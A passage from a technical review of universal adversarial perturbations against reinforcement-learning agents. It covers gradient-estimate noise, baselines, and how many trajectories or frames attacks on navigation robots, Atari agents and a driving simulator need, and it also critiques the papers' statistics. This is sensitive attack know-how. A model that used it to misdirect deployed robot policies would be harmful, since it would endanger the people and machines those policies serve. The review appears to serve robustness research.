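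Ying and colleagues' Reward UAP also leaves out the earlier rewards, but the second bound doesn't cover it because its estimator gives late steps full weight instead of shrinking them by γ^t. The estimator's variance can therefore keep growing with the episode's length, although the signal from the late steps grows too.

An attacker could reduce the noise further by lowering γ. For a simple policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the length of a gradient estimate is at most 2/(1 − γ)², apart from a term for regularisation. This limit is 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.9. But at γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for half a percent of an immediate one. The attacker would get a precise estimate of how to cause trouble in the next few steps, but would miss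 wrong turns that stop the robot from reaching its goal much later.

### What baselines and critics save

Subtracting a baseline from the returns can greatly reduce the variance, and it adds no bias because the baseline multiplies a ∇log π term that averages zero. If the returns in the earlier case are spread evenly between 6 and 7, and the size of the ∇log π sum is unrelated to the return, the variance is roughly proportional to the average squared return, which is about 42. Subtracting a baseline of 6.5 reduces that average to 0.083, so the attacker would need about 1/500 as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

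Wei and colleagues found an even larger effect in Pendulum. For an untrained policy and five-step episodes, the noise ratio was about 70,000 without a baseline. It fell to 10 when they subtracted the average return of a group of runs from the same start state. By the formula, 15 trajectories would give an accuracy of 0.015 without the baseline and 0.77 with it. They had rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, which left a large part common to all the returns and only small differences between them. Returns differ more in a navigation task where some runs succeed and others fail, so a baseline would help less there. Still, a baseline adds almost no computation, so it is hard to justify leaving it out, as Ying and colleagues' formula does.

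The average return is not quite the best constant to subtract. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the one that minimises the variance, an average in which each run counts in proportion to the squared length of its ∇log π sum:

b* = E[ return · ‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ]

Baselines can also change from step to step. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes GPOMDP, the second of Papini and colleagues' estimators, with a separate constant for each step of the episode. A critic predicts a baseline for each state. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines on two simulated walking robots: zero, the critic from training, and a much better value function fitted to five million state-action pairs. The critic from training reduced the variance somewhat, and the better value function reduced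 it a good deal more. The critic's predictions were off by about 50%, so an attacker who uses it should expect only part of the possible reduction in rollouts.

Using the critic as a baseline adds no bias, but using it in place of later rewards does. In that case, whether the critic or the observed return gives the more accurate direction depends on the number of trajectories, N. For example, if the critic's estimate has c = 0.8 and R = 5 and the observed return has c = 1 and R = 20, direction accuracy at 5 trajectories is 0.57 with the critic and 0.45 with the return. At 80 trajectories, it is 0.78 with the critic and 0.89 with the return. The critic is more accurate up to 21 trajectories, after which the return is.

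Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off between bias and noise in HalfCheetah. The estimates that used a critic always had a lower c than the critic-free ones, and they had a lower noise ratio in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic added bias without reducing the noise ratio.

Noise in the reward readings may matter less. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) measured the angle between estimated and exact gradients for 5 to 100 sampled runs, on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the rewards increased the error only slightly.

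### Guarantees take far more trajectories

The direction accuracy formula describes the average case. Papini and colleagues wanted a guarantee, because a bad update can cause damage when a policy learns on a physical machine. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, to show that the error of the estimate is at most √(V/(pN)) with probability at least 1 − p.

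An update is certain to help only if the error is smaller than the gradient. The condition for this, with a risk of failure p, is N ≥ V/(p‖ĝ‖²), and four times that number gives the largest guaranteed improvement per trajectory. If ĝ is about as long as the true gradient, the two thresholds are R/p and 4R/p. For R = 20 and a 5% risk of failure, they are 400 and 1,600 trajectories.

With 1,600 trajectories, the error has a 95% probability of being at most half the gradient's length, and an error that small ensures a direction accuracy of at least 0.87. The average accuracy reaches 0.87 after 60 trajectories. The guarantee needs 27 times as many because it has to hold even for distributions in which a few very rare runs account for most of the variance.

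In practice the gap is wider still, because a tester rarely knows V and must use an upper bound instead. Wei and colleagues found that the true variance was 36% to 55% of their bound C·H in Pendulum, but only about 2% in HalfCheetah. A tester who relied on the bound in a task like HalfCheetah would collect about 50 times as many trajectories as the same guarantee requires with the true variance. Sample-complexity bounds show what the number of trajectories depends on, but they are a poor guide to how many an attack needs.

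### How many independent samples a set of frames contains

Everything so far counts trajectories, which are independent if each starts afresh. Frames from one trajectory are not. Suppose that the gradient contributions of neighbouring frames have a correlation of ρ, those two frames apart ρ², and so on. The variance of an average over k frames is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of

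1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + … = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

as long as k is large enough for the correlation to die out within the sample. The effective sample size is therefore k(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With a correlation of 0.95, 600 frames are worth about 15 independent ones. At 0.9 they are worth 32, and at 0.99 only 3. An attacker who saves one frame from each of 15 separate runs would do as well as one who saves 600 in a row.

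Frames from one run stay partly correlated however far apart they are, for instance because they all show the same building. If the building accounts for 10% of the variance, even an unlimited number of frames from that run is worth at most 10 independent ones. The attacker needs frames from other buildings to get past that limit.

The correlation that matters is between gradient contributions, and it depends on the signal. For the plain objective, the contribution is a fixed function of the image, so similar images usually give similar contributions. For return-weighted signals, the randomly chosen action makes neighbouring ∇log π terms uncorrelated, but the returns that multiply them sum almost the same rewards, so one lucky success late in the run raises the weight of every earlier action. Treating each whole trajectory as one sample avoids having to account for these correlations.

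Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about training. Researchers report the number of state-action pairs, often around 2,000 per update, but the number of complete trajectories is much lower. For 500-step episodes, 2,000 pairs come from four trajectories.

### How noisy measured policy gradients are

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the usual 2,000 pairs give a reasonably accurate gradient estimate. They trained three simulated walking robots with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm. At several points in training, they froze the policy, computed ten gradient estimates, and compared them with a near-exact gradient, which they computed from ten million pairs for Humanoid, the hardest of the three. The correlation was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. The estimates were less accurate on Humanoid than on the simpler robots, and became less accurate as training went on.

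The robots still kept improving. McCandlish and colleagues explain that this can happen because the noise averages out over many small updates. An attacker with 15 trajectories in total doesn't have thousands of updates to average over.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the ten estimates with one another. Two independent estimates both contain noise, so their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + R/N), the square of the direction accuracy. If the cosine between them is only 0.05, each may still have an accuracy of 0.22.

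McCandlish and colleagues measured noise ratios for training on a range of tasks. For five-a-side matches of the video game Dota 2, the ratio was at least 10 million. They counted single observations, so the figure doesn't translate directly into trajectories, but it shows that the ratio for a complex task can be far above 20. The ratio was lower for one-on-one matches, and they suspect that gradients vary more in the team game because its situations are more varied.

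Wei and colleagues' measurements from 2026 do count trajectories. The noise ratios below are for their critic-free estimator with a group baseline, averaged over policies that were still improving. The last two columns apply the direction accuracy formula to them:

| Task | Steps per episode | Noise ratio R | Accuracy from 16 trajectories | Trajectories for an accuracy of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
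| Pendulum | 5 | 13 | 0.74 | 55 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 447 | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 533 | 0.17 | 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 144 | 0.32 | 610 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1,949 | 0.09 | 8,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 4,032 | 0.06 | 17,000 |

Even though these are small tasks with small networks, R = 20 lies near the bottom of the range. Episode length strongly affects the ratio, but not proportionally. Increasing it from 5 to 25 steps multiplied the ratio by about 34 in Pendulum and 14 in HalfCheetah, while increasing it from 25 to 200 steps multiplied the ratio by only about 1.2 and 2.1. One reason is that the true gradient also grew with episode length. The Pendulum policies at different lengths also came from training runs with different batch sizes, so episode length may not explain the whole pattern.

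Language models trained by reinforcement learning have noisy gradients too. *GradAlign* (2026) scores practice problems by how closely their gradients match the gradient from a validation set. To test the scores, it computes them twice with different random samples. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem to 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512, which still left noticeable noise in the ranking.

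### What carries over to perturbations of the observation

These measurements are all of the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, but an attacker needs the gradient with respect to δ, so the measured values of R do not carry over. Both gradients have the same form under the disturbed policy gradient theorem, an action's value times a gradient of its log-probability. The division of the variance by N, the direction accuracy formula and the argument for baselines therefore apply unchanged. The bounds on episode length also apply, except that κ and C now measure how sensitive the policy is to its input.

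For some networks the two gradients are exactly related. Suppose the first layer multiplies the whole observation s by a matrix W and adds biases b. Then W(s + δ) + b = Ws + (b + Wδ), so adding δ to every observation has the same effect as adding Wδ to the biases. The gradient with respect to δ is therefore Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to b. Camera policies usually start with a convolutional layer, which uses the same few weights and biases at every position in the image. Most perturbations then have no equivalent change in the parameters, so the exact relation no longer holds.

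There is also reason to expect a high noise ratio R at the start of an attack. If the victim were optimal, no δ could increase its return, so J(δ) would have its maximum at δ = 0, where the gradient would be zero and R would be infinite. Real victims are not optimal, but a well-trained one may be close enough that the gradient at δ = 0 is small compared with the noise. Wei and colleagues observed the corresponding effect in parameter gradients when training levelled off in Pendulum. The true gradient shrank and the noise ratio rose sharply.

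The attacker's first step may therefore be the least accurate. Once δ starts causing mistakes, the return may fall more steeply and the direction may become easier to estimate. This is deduced from the theory and not measured for universal perturbations, but it is a reason to spread the runs over several steps instead of using them all at δ = 0.

Experiments on image classifiers are closer to the attacker's situation because they use gradients with respect to the input. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) attacked classifiers with random weights or internal noise, so the gradient differs on each run. They computed each attack from 1, 5, 10 or 100 random samples. With more samples, the attack direction aligned better with the one that would fool the classifier, and fewer attacked images were still classified correctly. They note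 that attacks with many steps draw fresh samples at each step, so a few samples per step may be enough. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who collects new rollouts after each change of δ.

In their experiments, however, the attacker perturbs one known image, and all the randomness comes from the classifier. A robot's rollouts also vary in where they start and in what happens after each action, so an attacker estimating a universal perturbation has more sources of noise to average out.

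## An experiment with 5, 10 and 15 trajectories in simulated navigation

Only one published experiment seems to have varied the number of trajectories used to compute a universal perturbation and measured the damage. Ying and colleagues computed each of three attacks from 5, 10 and 15 trajectories and recorded how often a simulated robot still reached its goal. One attack became much stronger at 15 trajectories, while the other two did not improve.

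### The task and the test scenes

*Habitat* (Savva, 2019) describes the robots' task. A robot starts at a random point in a building it has never seen and has to reach given coordinates without a map. It can turn 10 degrees, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeds only if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. The reward for each action is the number of metres by which it shortens the path to the goal, minus 0.01, and reaching the goal adds another 10.

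The robot also has GPS and a compass, which an attack on the camera image does not affect. These sensors help a great deal. A robot that Savva trained without a camera reached the goal in 62% of episodes in Gibson, a collection of scanned buildings, and in 35% in Matterport3D (MP3D), a collection of larger ones.

Ying and colleagues attacked two PPO robots from the Habitat baselines, one with a colour camera and one with a depth camera. They tested on 994 episodes in Gibson, 495 in MP3D and 100 in the small habitat-test set. Their main comparison allowed a typical change of 0.03 per input value. At Habitat's standard 256 × 256 pixels, that gives a depth image an l2 budget of 0.03 × 256, or about 7.7. This is enough to move about 59 pixels from one end of a 0-to-1 scale to the other if the rest are unchanged.

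The trajectory experiment used only the small set, to save computation. AI Habitat, the project behind the simulator, supplies three example scenes for testing its software, along with navigation episodes sampled from them. Its *Habitat Test Scenes Dataset* lists the scenes as a castle, an apartment and a synthetic room named after Van Gogh. The experiment was a narrow test because its hundred episodes covered at most these three scenes.

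### The results

The victim was the depth-camera robot, which reached its goal in 93% of these episodes without an attack. Under attack its success rates were:

| Attack | 5 trajectories | 10 trajectories | 15 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain universal objective | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Reward UAP (weights actions by the return) | 49% | 43% | 16% |
| Trajectory UAP (uses only whether the robot reached its goal) | 49% | 45% | 47% |

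The three attacks perform almost equally with five trajectories, and eight of the nine results lie between 43% and 51%. Ying and colleagues compared their attacks with the plain attack but not with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 93% to about 48% required a carefully chosen direction.

### Fewer runs were enough in the larger test sets

With five trajectories, Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP cut the depth robot's success to between 1% and 9% in Gibson and MP3D, compared with 49% in the small set. The number of trajectories an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the environment, and 15 isn't a general rule.

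An earlier version of the paper suggests that even one trajectory can be enough. It gives these results for the depth robot, with each attack computed from a single run:

| Attack | Gibson: success | Gibson: reward | Gibson: collisions | MP3D: success | MP3D: reward | MP3D: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | – | 69% | – | – |
| Plain universal objective | 8% | −8.30 | 84 | 2% | −11.70 | 102 |
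| Reward UAP | 13% | −7.34 | 173 | 4% | −11.02 | 201 |
| Trajectory UAP | 3% | −6.32 | 259 | 2% | −7.40 | 229 |

These success rates are much lower than those of Savva's robot without a camera, so the perturbations seem to have misdirected the robot rather than just made the image useless. The comparison is rough, because a robot that has learned to rely on its camera would also cope badly with losing it. In Gibson, Savva measured a success rate of 3% for a robot that moves at random.

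Reward UAP aims to minimise the reward, but with one run the plain attack reduced it more in both sets. In Gibson, the robot also succeeded less often under the plain attack, in 8% of episodes against 13%, a gap of more than three standard errors for 994 episodes. We would expect this from the trade-off between noise and bias, and Ying and colleagues also attribute it to the shortage of trajectories.

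The rewards also show that the attacks caused different kinds of failure. A full episode of 500 actions loses 5 points to time penalties, and any further loss must come from moving away from the goal. If the reward was the one Savva describes, the plain attack left the Gibson robot on average at least 4 metres further from its goal than it started, compared with at least 1.6 metres for Trajectory UAP. Under Trajectory UAP, the robot failed more often but did not stray as far, and it hit obstacles about three times as often. Which attack is strongest depends on whether the attacker cares about missed goals, distance or collisions.

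### An earlier comparison of one and five runs

The earlier version also contains a smaller trajectory experiment on the same 100-episode set. Without an attack, the victim in this experiment reached its goal in only 59% of episodes, so the robot or the conditions must have differed from those in the later experiment.

The table for this experiment has an error. Besides success, it reports SPL, which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took, or by 1 if the robot's path was no longer. SPL can therefore never exceed the success rate, but in four of the six attacked rows it does. The authors probably swapped the two columns in those rows. Taking the larger number in each row as the success rate gives:

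| Attack | 1 trajectory | 5 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain universal objective | 15% | 9% |
| Reward UAP | 22% | 1% |
| Trajectory UAP | 7% | 10% |

As in the later experiment, only Reward UAP clearly improved with more trajectories, which makes the later result more believable. But it needed far fewer of them here. Five trajectories cut the victim's success rate to 1%, compared with 49% in the later experiment. The test set has the same name and size in both, so the number of trajectories an attack needs must also depend on something besides the environment, either the victim or some detail of the attack that changed between the two versions.

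### Which differences are larger than chance

A success rate measured on a sample of episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of independent episodes. For 49% and 100 episodes this is 5 percentage points, and for 16% it is 3.7. The error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For the later experiment this gives:

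| Comparison | Fall in success (points) | Standard error | Fall divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward UAP, 5 to 10 trajectories | 6 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward UAP, 10 to 15 trajectories | 27 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Trajectory UAP, 5 to 15 trajectories | 2 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain objective, 5 to 15 trajectories | −1 | 7.1 | −0.1 |

The difference between 5 and 10 trajectories could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall to an 8-point rise. The difference between 10 and 15 is more than four standard errors, which chance in the test episodes would almost never produce.

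These errors could be too large or too small. In the earlier version, Ying and colleagues ran each episode three times and averaged the results. If they did so again, the errors could be up to 42% smaller, but the step from 5 to 10 trajectories would still be only about 1.5 standard errors. However, episodes in the same scene resemble one another, which makes the errors larger. With 33 episodes in each of three scenes and a correlation of just 0.05 between episodes in a scene, 100 episodes carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The step from 10 to 15 then shrinks to 2.7 standard errors, which is still hard to attribute to chance. The real figure is probably higher, because if every attack faced the same episodes, an easy scene would raise all the success rates together.

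### The luck of which trajectories were drawn

These errors don't include the variation that comes from which trajectories the attacker happens to draw. To fill one cell of the table, an attacker draws some trajectories, computes one δ from them and tests that δ on 100 episodes. Testing on more episodes would only measure that δ more precisely. Someone planning an attack or a robustness test wants to know how well a δ from another 15 trajectories would have worked, which can only be learned by repeating the whole procedure with fresh trajectories. Ying and colleagues report no spread over such repeats.

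Even a little of this luck could undermine the main result. If the success rate had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across draws, the 27-point fall would be only about two standard errors. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the fall would be less than one standard error.

Spreads of that size occur with universal perturbations. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-arm policies that had learned from human demonstrations. One type of policy had an average success rate of 47% under attack when lifting a cube, with a standard deviation of 34 points over three random seeds. Chance variation in the 50 episodes per seed would account for only about 7 points. The seeds may also have involved different trained policies, so randomness in computing δ isn't the only possible cause. Still, an error bar based only on the number of test episodes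 would have been far too small.

Ying and colleagues' own results, however, vary less than they should if the draw of trajectories mattered greatly. The eight results between 43% and 51% presumably come from separately computed perturbations, yet their standard deviation is 2.6 points, less than would be expected from independent test episodes alone. The earlier version also reports results for Trajectory UAP with five step sizes, and success stayed between 2% and 6%.

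But luck could still explain the result if most draws give a mediocre δ that leaves success near 48% and an occasional draw finds a direction that makes the robot fail far more often. That would produce a table like this one, with eight similar results and one outlier. Even if the outlier had nothing to do with the number of trajectories or the type of attack, it would have a one-in-nine chance of landing in the cell that best fits a real effect, Reward UAP with 15 trajectories. That chance is too high to rule out luck from this table alone. The earlier experiment makes luck less plausible, because Reward UAP with the most trajectories also did best there. Three or four repeats of the 10- and 15-trajectory cells would do much to settle the question.

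### Was the cause a more accurate gradient?

Ying and colleagues attribute the improvement to Reward UAP estimating the disturbed value function, Q_δ, more accurately with more trajectories. The estimate for any single action still rests on one run's return-to-go, but the average over all runs becomes more accurate, which improves the direction of δ. Their explanation is reasonable but untested, because they report neither the variance of their gradient estimates nor the cosine between two independent ones.

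The results don't fit this explanation very well. By the direction accuracy formula, going from 5 to 10 trajectories should help the attack more than going from 10 to 15, yet the robot's success rate fell by 6 points in the first step and by 27 in the second. A more accurate direction could still produce this pattern if the robot fails only once its mistakes become frequent, as in the example of the two junctions. That is quite possible, but it is an additional assumption.

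Averaging over more runs should also make Trajectory UAP's gradient more accurate, yet with 15 trajectories it left the robot's success rate at 47%, against 16% for Reward UAP. The most likely reason is that its signal is much noisier at the start. An undisturbed robot that succeeds 93% of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding in all of five runs and a 34% chance of succeeding in all of fifteen. When every run succeeds, the attacker has no failures to compare them with and learns only how quickly each run ended. The reward, by contrast, changes with every metre the robot gains or loses. If this is right, Trajectory UAP may need more than 15 trajectories before it starts to improve.

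The attack may instead have improved because the attacker updated δ more often. The published text doesn't state how many trajectories each update used. If each used five, the table's three columns correspond to one, two and three updates, and only the second and third updates could use trajectories in which δ already caused mistakes.

The earlier version gives this explanation some support. It argues that with more samples, the sampled policy gets closer to the one finally attacked, and it illustrates this by comparing the fifth change in δ with the first. This implies that the five trajectories were used in five updates, one per update, while the single trajectory was used in one. Reward UAP's improvement from 22% to 1% therefore came with both five times the data and five times the updates, and their effects can't be separated.

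In that version, Trajectory UAP updated δ at every step of its single run. It did better in Gibson than Reward UAP, which updated δ once, after a single run (3% against 13%). The two attacks also used different signals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates. An experiment that isolated it would keep the total at 15 runs and compare one update using all fifteen, three updates using five runs each, and fifteen updates using one run each.

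A simpler explanation, that small samples miss whole scenes, doesn't fit the results. If each trajectory is equally likely to come from any of three scenes, a sample of 5 misses at least one scene 38% of the time, a sample of 10 does so 5% of the time and a sample of 15 less than 1%. Most of the improvement should then have come between 5 and 10 trajectories, and all three attacks should have shared in it, but neither happened.

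### Claims that go beyond the tables

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its data. The earlier version says that Trajectory UAP beat both other attacks on success rate and SPL in every setting, but for the depth robot in MP3D it tied with the plain attack on both measures. It also says that only Reward UAP gained from using five trajectories, but the robot's success rate under the plain attack fell too, from 15% to 9%. A change that small could be chance.

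Ying and colleagues conclude from their theorem that averaging gradients while ignoring the value of actions is not optimal. Their theorem concerns the exact gradient, though, and a handful of trajectories may not be enough to estimate it. With 5 or 10 trajectories in the small test set, the plain attack did about as well as both of theirs, and with one trajectory in Gibson it beat Reward UAP.

### No replication so far

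As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, whether with more draws, more trajectories or another victim. The closest later work is *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026), which cites the paper and also adds one fixed perturbation to everything a navigating robot sees. However, its robots follow written instructions phrased like speech, and its attack searches smooth noise patterns by trial and error, without gradients. *AdvNav* reports that success or failure alone gives a search too little guidance, which bears on Trajectory UAP too. Its attack therefore also scores the robot's distance from the goal and how close the robot came to choosing a wrong action.

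Kalra and colleagues varied the perturbation budget from 0 to 0.125 but not the number of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used Tekgul and Marchal's universal attack for comparison. That attack and the fixed perturbation of Jin and colleagues both rely on clean recordings, so neither can show whether fresh disturbed runs help. The evidence on trajectory counts therefore still comes from one research group and one simulator, and the published experiment gives nine success rates.

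## Experiments that count frames or demonstrations

Several other studies computed a fixed perturbation from a limited sample and measured the damage, but they counted the sample in frames, recorded episodes or demonstrations. Some of these attacks needed very little data. In a driving simulator, ten frames from the start of an episode were enough to remove nearly all of a car's score. However, most of these attacks ignore how much a changed action reduces the return, so they are weak evidence of how many rollouts a return-weighted attack needs.

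### Averaging over the opening frames

Xiao and colleagues let the victim act undisturbed for the first k frames of an episode. For each of these frames, the attacker computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change the pixels to push the victim towards a bad action. The attacker then averages the k gradients, builds one perturbation from the average, and adds it to every later frame of the episode.

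The victims in the image-based tasks were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of every action and take the best one. They played Pong and the racing game Enduro, and drove a car in the simulator TORCS. For TORCS, the published version of the study gives scores over the first 500 frames. The undisturbed car scored 571, and a white-box attack recomputed for every frame cut this to 6. Fixed perturbations with an l∞ budget of 0.05 gave these scores:

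| Source of the fixed perturbation | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 582 | 604 |
| All k frames, exact gradients | 9 | 23 |
| All k frames, gradients estimated from queries | 9 | 27 |
| The fifth of the frames with the most varied action values (2 or 12 frames) | 401 | 30 |
| The fifth with the least varied action values (2 or 12 frames) | 572 | 303 |

Ten opening frames are enough when the attacker averages over all of them. The car collects points before the attack starts, and it has 50 more frames to do so at k = 60 than at k = 10, so the higher scores at k = 60 don't mean that the extra frames weakened the attack.

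Xiao and colleagues conclude that 10 frames may be too few and that 60 work reasonably well. Their table supports this only for attackers who use a fifth of the frames, and so compute the perturbation from 2 frames out of 10 or 12 out of 60.

Doubling the two-frame attack's budget to 0.10 lowered the car's score only from 401 to 387. An attack in an inaccurate direction may therefore stay weak even with a much larger budget.

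Two frames did much worse than ten, which is surprising because consecutive frames look nearly alike. Perhaps the gradient changes much faster than the image. Chance may also have contributed. The table shows no spread over repeated episodes, and random noise apparently raised the car's score by up to 6%, which suggests the scores vary by at least that much.

The 2019 preprint shows results for the other games as graphs, again using only the fifth of the frames whose action values varied most. In Pong, a perturbation from just two frames (k = 10) was enough for a strong attack. In Enduro, 32 frames (k = 160) worked better than 2 or 12 (k = 10 or 60). Enduro needed more frames than TORCS even though Xiao and colleagues describe it as a simpler driving task. They attribute the difference to the budget, which was at most 0.01 in Enduro and at least 0.05 in TORCS.

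They also report that in each environment at least one value of k gave a reasonably good attack. This is a weak claim, because an attacker with only one episode can't try several values and keep the best.

The published version fixes k at 60 for the other environments, and so uses 12 frames everywhere. Besides the two games, it includes HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots. These are the scores over 500 frames:

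| Environment | Budget | No attack | Recomputed for every frame | Fixed, from 12 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,731 | 1,844 |

In Hopper, the fixed perturbation did almost as much damage as one recomputed for every frame. In HalfCheetah, the fixed perturbation had no effect at a budget of 0.005 but cut the score by 82% at 0.01. The recomputed attack was also weak at the smaller budget, so the main problem was probably the perturbation's size. In Enduro, the recomputed attack succeeded at both budgets while the fixed one fell well short, so the fixed perturbation's direction was probably the problem. The preprint's result with k = 160 suggests that more frames might have helped.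 However, the fixed attack in this table also estimated the gradient for only some of the pixels, which may explain part of the gap.

### Choosing frames where mistakes are costly

The selection is based on how much a mistake matters in each frame. On an empty straight road, steering slightly left or right may lead to the same result, while just before a bend one action may be far better than the others. Xiao and colleagues measure this by the variance of the victim's action values in each frame, and keep the 20% of frames with the highest variance.

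In TORCS, an attack using the 12 frames with the highest variance left the car with 30 points, compared with 303 for the 12 frames with the lowest variance and 27 for all 60 frames. Selecting the high-variance frames therefore saved four fifths of the gradient computations and made the attack only slightly weaker. The attacker still has to observe all 60 frames before choosing among them, so selection does not reduce the amount of play needed.

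The experiment didn't test 12 frames chosen at random, so we can't tell whether the high-variance frames are more useful than average or the low-variance ones are less useful. If 12 random frames also left the car with about 30 points, the attacker could skip the ranking.

Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that high-variance frames are the better ones to attack. It compares two attacks, each of which changes the observation at a single step. An attack at step m replaces the best action aₘ with a worse action âₘ, and so reduces the discounted return by

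γᵐ · [Q(sₘ, aₘ) − Q(sₘ, âₘ)].

The claim is that this loss is larger at whichever step has the higher variance of action values. The proof needs several assumptions that the statement of the result leaves out:

- The step with the higher variance must also have the larger range of action values. This need not be true. Values of 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a variance of 33 and a range of 10, while values of 12, 6, 6 and 0 have a variance of 24 and a range of 12. The worst mistake costs more in the second state, although its variance is lower.
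- The attack must cause a costlier mistake where the range is larger. An attack might instead push the victim to its second-best action, which could be nearly as good as the best.
- The victim must act optimally at every other step.
- If the high-variance step comes later, its loss must still be the larger one after discounting. At γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much.

Even with these assumptions, the result is about which frame to disturb, but the actual attack disturbs every frame after the first k and uses the selected frames only to compute the perturbation. A mistake on a selected frame could badly hurt the victim even if the gradient from that frame is useless on other frames.

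The disturbed policy gradient theorem gives a better reason for selecting frames. States where all actions have the same value contribute nothing to the gradient of the return. Dropping low-variance frames removes states where the values are nearly equal, so it crudely accounts for action values in an attack that otherwise ignores them.

### Perturbations from one recorded episode

Tekgul and Marchal gave their attacker one complete episode of undisturbed play to record. The attacker computes a perturbation from the recording and uses it in later episodes. Their main method adapts the iterative procedure that Moosavi Dezfooli proposed for image classifiers:

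1. Keep only the recorded states where the victim's preferences between actions vary at least as much as they do on average over the episode.
2. Start with a perturbation of zero and go through these states one by one.
3. If the current perturbation does not change the victim's action in a state, find the smallest addition that does, add it, and bring the result back within the budget.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the states, or until the attacker reaches a set number of passes.

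The method has two versions. One computes a separate pattern for each of the four images the agents see at once, while the stricter version uses the same pattern for all four. Tekgul and Marchal compared both with two forms of the averaged-gradient attack. The original form computes a new perturbation from the opening frames of every episode. The other computes a perturbation once, from the opening frames of the recording, and never changes it.

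They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C on Pong, Freeway and Breakout. At a budget of 0.01, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. The version with separate patterns cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of algorithm and game at a budget of 0.004. The stricter version became effective at about 0.006.

At a budget of 0.01, the attacks on the DQN agents differed little in average score over ten episodes. The worst possible score is −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

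| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Recomputed for every frame | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged gradient, opening frames of each episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| Averaged gradient, opening frames of the recording | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| Iterative method, separate patterns | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| Iterative method, one pattern | −19.8 | 4.0 |

One recorded episode was clearly enough to attack these agents. Their scores were so close to the minimum that an attack computed from ten recordings could not have lowered them much further. The experiment did not vary the length or number of recordings, so it is unknown whether less data would have been enough, or whether more would have helped at smaller budgets.

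The averaged gradient did as well as the iterative method here, although it doesn't select important states. So neither selection nor repeated correction seems to have been necessary for these games at this budget.

How much data an attack needs also depends on the victim. Tekgul and Marchal repeated the attacks on a Pong agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method for making policies robust. At a budget of 0.01 the agent still won every game 21–0, but at 0.02 it lost nearly every point under all the universal attacks. On Freeway, a robustly trained agent still scored 21 of its usual 30 points at a budget of 0.05. A tester who tried only one budget could easily blame a failed attack on too little data when the budget was too small.

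The attacks were much weaker on two simulated walking robots, where they needed a budget of about 0.2 to work well. Because the robots' actions are continuous, the attacker had no list of action values and instead used the victim's critic to find perturbed states with a low V(s). Tekgul and Marchal give the same reason for the weakness as Zhang and colleagues, which is that a low V(s) need not lead to a bad action. A longer recording would not remove that bias.

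#### How much the opening frames vary

The original averaged-gradient attack was the least reliable attack Tekgul and Marchal tested. Its effect varied widely against the A2C agent on Breakout, which they attribute to differences in the victim's behavior between episodes. It also varied widely against the PPO agent on Freeway, where they argue that the opening frames held too little information about the rest of the episode.

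These fluctuations are rare evidence of how much an attack's results depend on the sample it uses. The original attack computes a new δ for each episode, so the spread of its scores includes differences between samples. In Pong, its standard deviation was 3.0 points, against 0.0 for the same method applied to a recording. But if the attacker kept the same recording for all ten test episodes, the 0.0 only shows that one δ worked every time, and another recording might have produced a worse one.

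#### A fixed pattern for every action

Some attackers want to control the victim, not just make it fail. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) showed that an attacker can make Atari agents follow a policy the attacker chooses. Tekgul and Marchal explain that the attacker prepares a different universal perturbation for each action and, at each step, adds the one for the action the attacker wants.

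The perturbation therefore changes during the game, but the attacker computes all the patterns in advance and only has to choose between them. The attacker has to estimate several patterns from the sample instead of one, so a game with six actions needs six. But the attacker can measure success on a single frame, by checking whether the victim takes the intended action, which avoids the noise in how episodes end.

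### When the images have nothing in common

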